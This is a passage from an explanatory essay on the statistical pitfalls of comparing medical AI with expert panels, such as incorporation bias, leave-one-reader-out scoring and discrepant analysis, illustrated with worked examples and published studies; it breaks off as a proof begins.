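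The managers looked for an explanation in how the developers had produced their labels and comparisons. For the mammogram tool, radiologists had read each image without the patient's earlier ones, so that people and software would have the same information. One manager called this "not even close to real practice". Radiologists consider it malpractice to ignore earlier images.

The hospital's own labels were unreliable too. Its radiologists used several methods to judge a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and these could give different answers. A manager assessing the bone-age tool said, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." When the managers projected one of their own brain-tumor outlines on a screen, they found they would have drawn the borders in quite different ways.

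These trials can't show how much the labels contributed to the disappointing results, because the patients and working methods also changed. Some failures were obvious regardless of the labels, such as a tumor outline that included part of the scalp. In other cases, the hospital's standard may have been worse than the developers'. For example, the mammogram tool's developers had checked it against biopsies, while the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion, which would make even a good tool look worse.

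The managers went ahead with three of the five tools anyway. They thought their existing methods for measuring brain tumors and bone age were poor enough that an imperfect tool might improve on them. The third tool moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, and they could tolerate some false alarms from it because a radiologist would still read every X-ray.

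## Are readers favoured when they helped to form the consensus?

Many studies compare an AI with the same clinicians whose votes produced the labels. This incorporation bias favours the clinicians, and the advantage is large when the panel is small.

If three independent readers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A member disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues vote the other way, which happens when the member is right and both colleagues are wrong (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% of cases) or the member is wrong and both colleagues are right (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%). The member therefore matches the consensus label in 84% of cases, while an equally good reader from outside the panel matches it in only 73.8% (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104). An outside AI would need to be right about 93% of the time to match the label as often as the member does,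 and even a flawless AI would lead the member by less than six percentage points.

The member's whole advantage comes from cases on which the other two readers split. In these cases, 32% of the total, the member casts the deciding vote, so the label always matches the member's reading. In the other 68%, the member's vote can't change the label, and the member and the outsider match it equally often (76.5%).

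Ties among the other members are rarer in larger panels, so a vote is worth less:

| Readers on the panel | Majority's true accuracy | Member's score | Equally good outsider's score | True accuracy an outside AI needs to tie with the member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.4% | 76.5% | 85.6% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 82.8% |

Shared mistakes also reduce panel members' advantage, because an outsider who misreads the same films as the panel agrees with it more often. But the advantage is largest on panels of three, which is the typical size.

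### Leaving one reader out

The usual remedy is a leave-one-reader-out comparison:

1. Set aside one reader's labels.
2. Form a reference from the remaining readers' labels.
3. Score the absent reader against that reference.
4. Score the AI against the same reference.
5. Repeat for every reader, then compare the AI's scores with the readers' scores, pair by pair.

Removing each reader from the consensus used to mark them stops their own vote from counting towards their mark, but it leaves an odd-numbered panel with an even number of readers, who can tie. With a panel of three, two remain, and there is no majority whenever they differ. Researchers can then drop the case, count it as negative, ask another expert, or give half a mark for agreeing with one of the two.

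Dropping the tied cases removes exactly those on which a member was automatically marked correct. In the worked example, the member and the equally good outsider then both score 76.5%, as they should. But this discards 32% of the cases, which in practice will tend to be the hard ones. Breaking ties with a coin toss keeps every case, but the consensus of two readers who are each 80% accurate is then right only 80% of the time, no better than one reader alone.

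### A seizure detector, scored with and without each reader's vote

Electrographic status epilepticus is prolonged or repeated seizure activity that shows on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical signals. It needs urgent treatment, and experts often disagree about whether a recording shows it. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) tested a program called Clarity on 604 recordings from a portable headband. Five experts read all the recordings, and two more read 382 of them. The experts had no clinical information about the patients.

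By majority vote, eight recordings were positive. Clarity flagged seven of the eight, a sensitivity of 87.5%, with a specificity of 93.9%. The researchers then left out each reviewer in turn:

| Reviewer | Sensitivity, own vote counted | Sensitivity, own vote left out | Clarity's sensitivity, same reviewer left out | Positives remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 8 |
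| 3 | 40% | 25% | 75% | 4 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 5 | 75% | 60% | 100% | 5 |
| 6 | 87.5% | 75% | 100% | 4 |
| 7 | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 3 |

Leaving each reviewer's own vote out of the consensus lowered the reviewers' median sensitivity from 75% to 60%. Clarity's median sensitivity was 100%. The reviewers still had the higher median specificity, at 98.7% against Clarity's 93.5%. Reviewers 3 and 7 read only the 382 recordings.

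Some of that 40-point gap in sensitivity comes from the way the study handled ties. A recording counted as positive only if more than half of the reviewers called it positive. That took three votes from five reviewers, and still took three when one reviewer was left out, so leaving someone out could remove positives but never add any.

For reviewer 1, three of the eight positive recordings no longer counted as positive. Reviewer 1 had called all three positive, so three hits became false alarms. Clarity had flagged two of them. The third had been its only miss, so its sensitivity rose to 100%.

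Clarity also called recordings positive more often than most reviewers did. It flagged 43 recordings, 36 of which were negative by the majority's labels. Reviewer 6 found as many of the eight positives with about ten false alarms. Even when reviewer 6's own vote is left out, Clarity found only one more positive than reviewer 6 did (four against three), with about 25 more false alarms. Alsherbini and colleagues point out that 34 of the 36 recordings were abnormal in some other way. A hospital might well want to know about those, but they aren't cases of the target condition.

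Each leave-one-out sensitivity is also based on only three to eight recordings, so a single recording changes it by at least 12 points and sometimes by 33. The reported significance (p = 0.039) comes from seven comparisons that reuse the same few positives. When Alsherbini and colleagues kept only recordings on which at least 80% of reviewers agreed, two positives remained, and Clarity found both but raised 28 false alarms.

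They also formed every possible panel of three from the five reviewers who had read every recording. The panels classed between 4 and 18 of the 604 recordings as positive, with a median of 10. Against these panels, Clarity's median sensitivity was 71.4%, compared with 50% for the reviewers outside the panel, and its specificity was again lower (93.9% against 98.4%). The direction of the result was therefore the same in both designs, although Clarity's sensitivity was nearly 30 points lower than its leave-one-out median.

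Ceribell, which makes the headband and Clarity, is among the authors' affiliations and owns the reviewers' readings. The paper acknowledges the small number of positives and says it measures agreement with a majority of experts rather than with the truth. It offers reasonable evidence that, judged by that agreement, Clarity is more sensitive and less specific than a typical reviewer, but it doesn't show that Clarity is better overall.

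### What happens when the tied cases are dropped

In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026), three retina specialists graded 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye for three diseases. The researchers scored each specialist against the other two and left out ties, meaning photographs on which those two disagreed. This removed at most 0.6% of photographs for retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) and 2.3% for diabetic retinopathy (damage caused by diabetes). It removed between 6.1% and 11.6% for age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages central vision and is hard to distinguish from normal ageing in its early stages.

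Reader 2 diagnosed AMD much less often than the others did, with a sensitivity of 64.6% against 98.6% for reader 1 and 93.9% for reader 3. The published figures imply that readers 1 and 3 saw AMD in 302 photographs where reader 2 did not. These count as misses when reader 2 is tested, but they are excluded when reader 1 or reader 3 is tested, because the two readers who set the reference then disagree. The reference therefore contains 854 cases of AMD for reader 2 but only 560 for reader 1.

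The study's main question was whether software could save specialists' time. In a simulation, the software cleared the photographs it judged free of disease, and a specialist's reading decided the rest. A photograph counted as positive only if both the software and the specialist called it positive, so adding the software could never raise sensitivity or lower specificity. Average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4% for diabetic retinopathy and from 85.7% to 84.5% for AMD, and stayed at 98.1% for vein occlusion.

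The software seemed to improve reader 1's diagnosis of AMD, raising specificity from 92.0% to 96.1%. It did this by marking as free of AMD about half of the 473 photographs that only reader 1 had called diseased. Reader 1 may have seen AMD where there was none, or the software and the other two readers may have missed early disease. The labels don't show which explanation is right.

Park and colleagues warn that dropping the disputed photographs may have inflated both the accuracy and the time saved. The software referred 19.6% of all the photographs to a specialist for possible AMD, compared with 13.5% to 16.8% in the sets without disputed photographs. A supplementary analysis gives the best and worst cases by counting every dropped photograph as right, then every one as wrong. More studies should do this, because it shows how much a result depends on the missing cases. At least one author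 is affiliated with VUNO, which makes the software.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the leave-one-out idea into a formal test of whether a language model can replace a person in labelling data. The test needs a group of human annotators, preferably at least three, who have labelled the same items.

For each item, the researcher sets aside one reader and counts how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with the excluded reader. Whichever has more agreement gets a point, and if the counts are equal, both do. Tied items therefore stay in the comparison. For example, if the two remaining readers disagree on a yes/no question, the model and the excluded reader each match one of them, so both get a point.

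The model beats an annotator if its share of points is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, which is included because models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers. The winning rate is the share of annotators that the model beats, after correcting for multiple tests. A model passes if its winning rate is at least 50%.

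The allowance can be very generous. Against the three 80% readers in the worked example, a coin flip would earn a point on 74% of cases and each reader on 92%, a gap of 18 points. With enough cases, the coin would therefore pass at an allowance of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller allowance when annotators agree poorly, as these three would. At 0.1, a model would need a true accuracy above 63%. With no allowance it would need more than 80%, so the test would favour whichever was truly more accurate, the model or the reader, provided that their errors were independent.

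At least one of six models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation passed the test on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. One dataset consisted of skin-lesion photographs labelled by undergraduates. On it, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators, while GPT-4o beat none. The models did well on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Passing the test on this dataset shows that a model can replace a student annotator, not that it can outperform a panel of dermatologists.

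### Does the test reward agreement over accuracy?

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the annotators' majority vote would do best on their test. If the absent annotator voted with the majority, the model gives the same answer and ties. If not, the majority's answer had at least as many votes as the absent annotator's. Setting that annotator aside removes a vote only from their answer, so more of the remaining annotators agree with the model. A tie also earns a point, so the model gets one on every item, whether or not the majority was right.

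So the test rewards agreement over accuracy, although the difference can be small. In the worked example, a model that always matched the majority would earn a point on 100% of cases while being right on 89.6%. A flawless model would earn a point on 99.2%, since it fails to earn one only when all three readers make the same mistake, which happens in 0.8% of cases if the readers are independent. If a shared habit made all three wrong on 10% of cases, the flawless model would earn no points on those cases.

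The test was designed for tasks that have no trusted answers, and a different version is recommended for claims that a model outperforms people. In that version, correct answers replace the remaining annotators, and the allowance is zero. In the paper's example, a model scores 70 on an exam on which three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model is above the human average of 60, but its winning rate is only one in three.

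There is some evidence that agreement is a good guide to accuracy on easier tasks. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a related test that replaces one person's label per item with the model's and measures how much the panel's agreement falls. They tried it on everyday photographs with known labels, which people classified correctly 94% of the time. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

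Omar and colleagues also simulated a bias that the people and the model shared. Worse models still passed less than 5% of the time, but the paper acknowledges that such a bias limits every test that relies on human labels. Photographs of everyday objects are a favourable case, because people seldom get them wrong. The results are much weaker evidence about conditions that experts often get wrong.

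### The panels in two early studies

In one of the best-known early studies of medical AI, the ophthalmologists who set the reference standard were also scored against it. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist. They tested it on two sets of retinal photographs, one graded by eight ophthalmologists and the other by seven. The majority decision was the reference, and a four-four tie counted as disease. The network's AUC was about 0.99 on both sets.

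Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* plots the network's results on the larger set as a curve and the eight ophthalmologists' results as dots. Each dot shows how well an ophthalmologist agreed with a majority that included their own vote. This favoured the ophthalmologists, but probably not by much, because a single vote among eight seldom decides the label. The panel was also unusually consistent, because the researchers had invited the graders who agreed most often with their own earlier readings.

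Later studies more clearly separated the readers being tested from those who set the reference. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), retinal specialists set the reference by adjudication, and the researchers compared the algorithm and general ophthalmologists with it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested an algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, using a reference set by a panel of international specialists. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders. The graders' own votes could not have influenced the reference, but the comparison still measures agreement with the specialists.

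Rajpurkar and colleagues recruited four Stanford University radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience for their 2017 study of CheXNet, a pneumonia detector. The radiologists did not vote on a consensus, but CheXNet's labels made up a quarter of the reference used to score each radiologist, which raised the radiologists' scores slightly.

A proper leave-one-out comparison would score both CheXNet and the radiologists against radiologists alone. Judging by the published averages, this would increase CheXNet's lead in F1 from about 0.05 to about 0.065. *Docs are ROCs* also points out that the CheXNet researchers first reported the radiologists' average sensitivity and specificity, and made F1 the main measure in a later revision.

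### What leaving one reader out does not fix

Removing a reader weakens the reference. If five independent readers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. If one leaves and ties are broken by a coin flip, the other four are right 89.6% of the time, the same as a panel of three. The weaker reference further shrinks the measured gap between a good AI and a mediocre reader.

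Each reader is also scored against a different reference. In the EEG study, reviewer 4 called recordings positive more readily than anyone else, and the panel without reviewer 4 found only three positives. The panel without reviewer 2, who was the most reluctant, found eight. It is reasonable to compare either reviewer with Clarity on the same reference, but the reviewers' scores can't be used to rank them against each other. An average over all the reviewers also mixes several definitions of the disease, some stricter than others.

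Readers who trained together may share habits, and leaving one of them out doesn't remove those habits from the reference. The excluded reader's shared mistakes are still scored as correct, and so are those of an AI that has learned them. In *CheXpert*, three of the five radiologists who set the reference for the test had also labelled the validation set, which developers normally use to choose between versions of a model. Choosing a version this way would tend to favour one that agrees with those three radiologists.

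Leave-one-out comparisons also test the AI against one person at a time, so they can't show whether it would beat the readers as a group. In *CheXpert*, the network outperformed each of three test-taking radiologists at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, but it did not outperform their majority vote.

With enough readers, researchers can compare an AI with a group while keeping that group out of the reference. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, did this for software that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. They collected 20 labels for each of 8,000 comments. They used ten of each comment's labels, drawn at random, to set the reference and pooled between one and ten of the others to make a human prediction. One person had an AUC of 0.885, three people together 0.955 and five 0.971. The software had 0.972, about the same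 as five people. On a second measure, which compared the software's scores with the share of people who saw an attack, it fell between three people and five.

Few medical studies could recruit 20 readers per case. Even this design compares the software only with the readers who make the rival prediction. It never tests the ten who set the reference, and the software's score against them is still subject to the ceiling.

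## What goes wrong when only the disagreements between AI and experts are re-examined?

When a study scores an AI against experts' labels, every disagreement counts as the AI's mistake, although some of the mistakes will be the experts'. One way to find out which is to ask someone else to review the disputed cases. This takes little work, because the AI and the experts usually agree about most patients. If the reviewer agrees with the AI, the researchers change the label and recalculate both scores. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, and some have objected to it since the 1990s. It doesn't correct mistakes that the AI and the experts share, and it gives the reviewer a lot of influence over the scores.

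### Chlamydia tests in the 1990s

The argument began with tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. Laboratories could diagnose it by growing the bacterium in culture, which rarely gives false positives but misses some infections. New tests, which copied the bacterium's DNA until there was enough to detect, found infections that culture had missed, but these counted as false positives when culture was the reference standard. An AI that is better than its expert panel is in much the same position.

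Researchers dealt with this by re-testing the samples on which culture and the new test disagreed, and revising the culture result when the re-test contradicted it. In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1996) objected that the revised sensitivity and specificity were too high, and would be even if the re-test were perfect.

The re-test could also be related to the test being evaluated. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* (2026) re-analyses data from patients who each had four chlamydia tests, and it allows for correlation between two of the tests because both amplify DNA. If one of these two tests is used to settle the other's disagreements with the reference standard, it may confirm the other's false positives.

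Researchers still use the method of re-examining only the disagreements. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010), re-testing the disputed samples raised a DNA test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and its sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2022) compared two commercial tests on urine and sent the 11 disputed chlamydia samples for DNA sequencing, which confirmed the Xpert result in only three. Xpert still had a reported sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 98.3%. A 2019 review, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, warned that recent studies of vaginal swabs may have overestimated the tests' accuracy because they used this method.

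### Two equally good readers and three arbiters

Take 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. The AI and the expert panel both have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and they make their mistakes independently. Rounded to whole patients, their answers are:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both positive** | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| **Only the AI positive** | 16 | 43 | 59 |
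| **Only the experts positive** | 16 | 43 | 59 |
| **Both negative** | 4 | 812 | 816 |

The AI finds 66 of the 125 patients the experts labelled positive, an apparent sensitivity of 53%. A perfect arbiter then examines the 118 disputed patients and identifies the 32 who are diseased. The researchers add these to the 66 agreed positives and count 98 diseased patients. The AI and the experts each flagged 82 of the 98, so both have a sensitivity of 83.7%.

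Both figures are too high. They leave out the four diseased patients whom everyone missed, and the 98 patients they do cover include two healthy ones whom everyone flagged, which are wrongly counted as successes.

Suppose next that the arbiter is perfect except in one disagreement in five, where they simply accept the AI's answer. The AI is right in half of those anyway, so the arbiter gives the wrong verdict on only about 12 patients in 1,000. But that is enough to make two equally good readers look quite different:

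| How the disputes were settled | AI sensitivity | Experts' sensitivity | AI specificity | Experts' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels stand | 53.0% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 76.5% | 76.5% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Perfect arbiter | 83.7% | 83.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Arbiter who follows the AI one time in five | 87.6% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| *True values* | *80%* | *80%* | *95%* | *95%* |

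An arbiter who deferred to the experts equally often would produce the same 11-point gap in the experts' favour.

The coin toss raises the AI's sensitivity by more than 23 points without using any information about the patients. Before the re-review, the panel is right by definition in every disputed case and the AI is wrong, so the AI's accuracy can only rise or stay the same. Each label the arbiter reverses makes the AI right and the panel wrong. Nobody reopens the agreed cases, where a reversal would make the AI wrong. If a paper reports that its AI's accuracy rose after experts reviewed the discrepancies, the rise itself is therefore not evidence for the AI. The share of disputes decided in the AI's favor can be evidence, if the arbiter is reliable.

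### Do the two biases cancel out?

Discrepant analysis has some merit, because an imperfect reference usually makes a new test look worse than it is, and revising the disputed labels makes the test look better. Statisticians, including Green and Hadgu, debated whether the two biases roughly offset each other, which would make the method less biased than leaving the labels alone. Miller's 1998 paper on the subject was subtitled "When Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right". Hawkins and colleagues concluded that either the original or the revised figure can be closer to the truth, depending on the circumstances.

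In the example above, the defenders would have a good case, because the revised sensitivity of 83.7% is much closer to the true 80% than the original 53% was. But that example assumes the AI and the panel err independently, so they made the same error on only six patients.

If both readers were as accurate as before but found the same patients difficult, they would share more errors. Say they both miss the same 15 diseased patients, instead of four, and both flag the same 30 healthy ones, instead of two. Scored against the panel's labels, the AI then has an apparent sensitivity of 84%, close to its true sensitivity. After a perfect arbiter settles the disagreements, its apparent sensitivity rises to 95.7%.

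Whether the re-review helps therefore depends on how often the AI and the panel are wrong about the same patient, which can't be measured by re-reviewing only their disagreements. There is reason to expect an AI that reads the same images as the panel to share many of its errors, as Cino and colleagues found with skin photographs.

### What the American regulator advises

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, held a meeting of its advisory panels on the problem in February 1998. The meeting eventually led to the FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The guidance calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference.

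Its example has 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an older one disagree about nine patients, and a perfect re-test favours the new test in eight. Revising the table accordingly gives the new test a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 100%, but its true sensitivity is 86.3%. Before the revision, the new test had picked up 90.9% of the older test's positives, which in this example is closer to its true sensitivity. The revised figure is too high because both tests were wrong about seven other patients, six of whom were ill, and re-testing only the disagreements missed these errors.

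The guidance accepts that re-testing disagreements with a true reference standard can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. In the example, the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, but both tests were also wrong about seven other patients. The new test therefore makes eight mistakes in 220 patients and the old test makes 15. The shared mistakes don't change the new test's lead of seven patients, but they do change the ratio, so it would be quite wrong to conclude from the disagreements alone that the new test makes an eighth as many mistakes.

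The FDA thinks an arbiter's verdicts provide "little or no useable information" about the new test if the arbiter is not a reference standard. This would rule out much AI research in which the arbiter is another radiologist looking at the same scan. The guidance allows an expert panel to construct a reference standard where none exists, for instance from a set of clinical criteria, but recommends that the panel do so independently of the new test's results.

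Researchers can re-test disputed cases without changing how they score them. *Evaluation of a fully automated “sample-to-result” PCR-based diagnostic test* (2025) re-tested every swab on which a new test for throat infections disagreed with culture, but still counted all of those swabs as the new test's errors when calculating its accuracy. This probably understates the new test's accuracy, but readers can see how the study handled the disagreements.

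### A pulmonary embolism study with 95 disputed scans

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) used discrepant analysis to compare how well commercial software and radiologists detected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The study used CT scans of 3,316 patients at a Dutch academic hospital. One radiologist or qualified trainee had reported each scan during routine work, without help from AI. The researchers later ran the software on the same scans.

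The report and the software both found an embolism in 633 patients and both found none in 2,588. They disagreed about the other 95. A chest radiologist and a second doctor reviewed those 95 scans separately, and a cardiothoracic radiologist decided the ones on which they differed. All three could see the original report and the software's output. Their verdicts were:

| | Arbiters: embolism | Arbiters: no embolism |
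|---|---|---|
| **Only the software flagged it** | 60 | 2 |
| **Only the report flagged it** | 23 | 9 |

The software was judged correct in 69 disputes and the reports in 25. (These counts add up to 94, and the published figures don't account for the remaining scan.) These judgments gave the software a sensitivity of 96.8%, compared with 91.6% for the reports, and a specificity of 99.9%, compared with 99.7%.

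Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not re-examine the 3,221 scans on which both sides agreed. They argue that a mistake made by both would not have affected the comparison.

Re-examining only the disagreements correctly shows which side was better at finding clots. The software found 60 of the disputed clots and the reports identified 23. Any missed clot discovered in the scans where both agreed would add one miss to each side, leaving the difference at 37.

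Re-examining only the disagreements can still make the scores wrong. Suppose that 1% of the agreed negatives, or 26 scans, did show a clot. The software's sensitivity would then be 93.4% and the reports' 88.4%. Suppose instead that 5% of the agreed positives were false alarms, which is plausible because Langius-Wiffen and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists often overdiagnose small clots. The software would then have 34 false positives instead of two, and its specificity would be 98.7%. That is still good, but the extra false positives matter for the paper's argument that checking the software's output would take radiologists hardly any effort.

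The defence also assumes that the arbiters were accurate and neutral, which is harder to know. They decided that 83 of the 94 disputed scans showed an embolism. The software had flagged 62 of the disputed scans and the reports only 32, so an arbiter who said "embolism" every time without looking at the scan would give the software a sensitivity of 95.6% and the reports 91.5%, almost the same as the published result. The sensitivities alone therefore show little more than that the software flagged more scans. The evidence that it was right to flag them is the arbiters' judgment, mostly about clots in the smallest branches of the arteries (46 of the 60 that the reports had missed), and readers often disagree about small clots.

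The arbiters would have had to favor the software heavily to create the whole result. If the two sides had been equally good, each would have been right in about 47 of the 94 disputes. For the software to win 69, the arbiters would have had to accept its answer in 22 of the 47 cases where it was wrong. If they had instead deferred to the software in one dispute in five and judged the rest correctly, it would still have been right in about 63 of the 94. So the study is decent evidence that the software made fewer mistakes on these scans than the routine reports did, but it compared the software with one reader working at normal speed, not with a panel.

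In an earlier study of the same software, which Langius-Wiffen and colleagues attribute to Cheikh and colleagues, the radiologists had better specificity than the software (99.1% against 95.8%). The software had higher sensitivity, but that difference could have been due to chance. The study covered 1,202 patients at three hospitals. A radiologist who could see both the report and the software's output set the reference, with a senior colleague available for doubtful cases. The two studies' results may differ because of their patients and scanners, or because of their arbiters.

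### An arbiter who nearly always sided with the radiologists

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) shows the opposite pattern. The study compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The tool finds lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers, and gives their size and position. It matched the report completely on 104 scans and differed in some way on 546. One of the three authors, a chest radiologist with 21 years' experience, reviewed the disputed scans while able to see both the report and the AI's output, and agreed with the original report on all but two.

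The paper concludes that the AI performed poorly, and that may well be true. But an arbiter who always sided with the radiologist's report would have produced nearly the same figures. The arbiter reviewed reports from the same hospital and knew which answer came from a radiologist and which from the software.

The disputed scans were also an unusual selection, because the radiologists could see the AI's output when they wrote their reports. Where they differed from it, they had presumably often considered the AI's answer and rejected it, so it would not be surprising if another specialist usually agreed with them. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues point out that access to the output could have made the reports agree with the AI more often, so the true disagreement might be greater. This is a fair point, since the radiologist may simply have followed the AI in some of the 104 agreements, but it doesn't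 make the arbiter more independent.

Some of the disputes were about a nodule's size rather than its presence, as when the AI measured 8 mm and the report gave 5 mm, and 206 of the 546 involved only minor nodules or details. The classification is also rather loose. The paper defines an "actionable" nodule as, in general, a solid or part-solid one of at least 6 mm, but two of its examples of missed actionable nodules measure 4 mm and 2 mm.

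In one study, unblinded arbiters upheld the AI in 73% of disputes, and in the other an unblinded arbiter upheld the radiologists in more than 99%. Both results could be correct, since the software and the tasks were different. But we can't tell from either design whether the decisions reflect the AI's accuracy or the arbiters' deference to the AI or loyalty to the radiologists.

### A veterinary study that gave the AI a vote

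Discrepant analysis lets the AI influence the reference indirectly, by determining which labels are reviewed. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025), the AI's own readings counted toward the reference. Eleven veterinary radiologists each read about half of 50 sets of X-rays of dogs and cats, and a commercial program read them all. A finding counted as abnormal if at least half of the observers, including the program, called it abnormal. With five or six radiologists per set on average, the program had roughly one vote in six.

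The program matched this consensus on 90.2% of findings, second only to the best radiologist at 91.0%. It had the highest specificity, at 94.4%, but its sensitivity of 68.8% was lower than that of ten of the 11 radiologists. Because 84% of the findings were normal, an observer who called everything normal would have matched the consensus 84% of the time.

In a published commentary under the same title, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) called the program's vote "a form of circular logic". They are right about the accuracy figures, since the vote is a direct case of incorporation bias. The criticism is weaker against the ranking, because the program and the radiologist had one vote each on any set of X-rays that the radiologist read. That is fairer than giving votes only to the clinicians, which favours them.

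Even with equal votes, the consensus can be biased against the program. If the program alone noticed a real abnormality, the radiologists would outvote it and the study would record a false alarm. Joslyn and colleagues also object to how the researchers turned written reports into labels. If a radiologist didn't mention a finding, the researchers assumed the radiologist thought it normal, but if the radiologist mentioned it and called it insignificant, they counted it as abnormal. Radiologists who sensibly left out trivial findings may therefore have been scored as missing them.

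Ndiaye and colleagues concede that the consensus may sometimes be wrong and that counting trivial findings affects the accuracy figures, but argue that the trivial findings don't matter for a relative comparison. This is close to the defence in the embolism study, where a mistake on a scan both sides agreed on lowered both scores equally. It works less well here, because the way the researchers coded unmentioned findings could lower a radiologist's score without lowering the program's.

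In its guidance, the FDA advises against any comparison in which the new test's result helps set the standard. Laboratories with several tests to compare can avoid this quite easily. In *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* (2022), researchers ran four tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea on every specimen and scored each test against the majority of the other three, much like a leave-one-reader-out comparison.

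### Blinding the arbiter and re-reading some agreements

The deference problem is fairly simple to remedy. The arbiter should read the disputed cases mixed in with agreed ones, without seeing the AI's output or the experts' labels. An arbiter who knows that every case is disputed also knows that either the AI or the panel called each one abnormal. If the arbiter needs to see the locations of suspected findings, the researchers can show the AI's and the experts' marks in the same style and without names. Blinding can't remove habits that the arbiter shares with the panel, so the researchers still need to find an arbiter whose errors favour neither side.

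Finding mistakes that the AI and the experts share requires re-examining some of their agreements as well. The FDA suggests applying the reference standard to all the disagreements and to a random sample of the agreements. Disagreements are then over-represented among the re-examined cases, so the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity give wrong results unless researchers weight each group by its share of all cases.

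Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to do this. Sort the patients into four groups, according to whether the new test and the old reference were positive or negative. Let N be the number of patients in a group, and r the share of the re-examined patients in that group who turn out to have the disease. Then N × r estimates how many people in the whole group have it, and:

sensitivity = (N × r, added up over the two groups where the new test was positive) ÷ (N × r, added up over all four groups)

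Their invented example has 3,000 specimens, with 200 from each group going to a perfect re-test:

| New test / old reference | Specimens (N) | Diseased among the 200 re-tested | Estimated diseased in the group (N × r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive / positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive / negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative / positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative / negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

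The new test found 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 diseased specimens, a sensitivity of 95.6% (±1.4 points). Its sensitivity against the old reference alone would have been 90%. Re-testing only the disagreements and revising the labels would have given 98.6%, which is too high but, in this case, closer to 95.6% than the uncorrected 90%. To get the same precision without using the earlier results to choose specimens, the researchers would have needed about 1,450 perfect tests instead of 800.

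The embolism study could have done something similar. If blinded experts had re-read a random 300 of the 2,588 agreed negatives and found no missed clots, we could be 95% confident that both sides had missed clots in no more than about 1% of the 2,588. If the arbiters' other verdicts were correct, the software's sensitivity would then be at least 93%. The arbiters would have had to read 395 scans, roughly four times as many as they did, but still far fewer than 3,316.

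Sampling works less well when shared misses are rare. In the example with 1,000 patients and independent errors, four of the 816 people whom both sides called healthy were actually ill. Re-reading 200 of those 816 cases would find one of the four on average, which would count as about four after weighting. But about a third of the time it would find none, and the estimated sensitivity would be too high again. If it found two, the estimate would be too low, at about 77%. For a stable estimate, the researchers would have to re-read most of the agreed negatives, or concentrate on those where the AI was least confident and adjust the weights to match.

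## Can statistics show superiority without any outside truth?

Re-reading disputed cases helps only if the arbiter is right. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proposed a test that needs only labels from several people and from the model. The test uses the people's agreement with one another to calculate an upper bound on their average true accuracy. It uses the model's agreement with the people's majority vote as a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. If the model's lower bound is higher than the people's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average person, even though nobody knows the correct answers.

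### A cap on the readers' accuracy

The cap works because readers who often disagree can't all be right. The proof has four steps:

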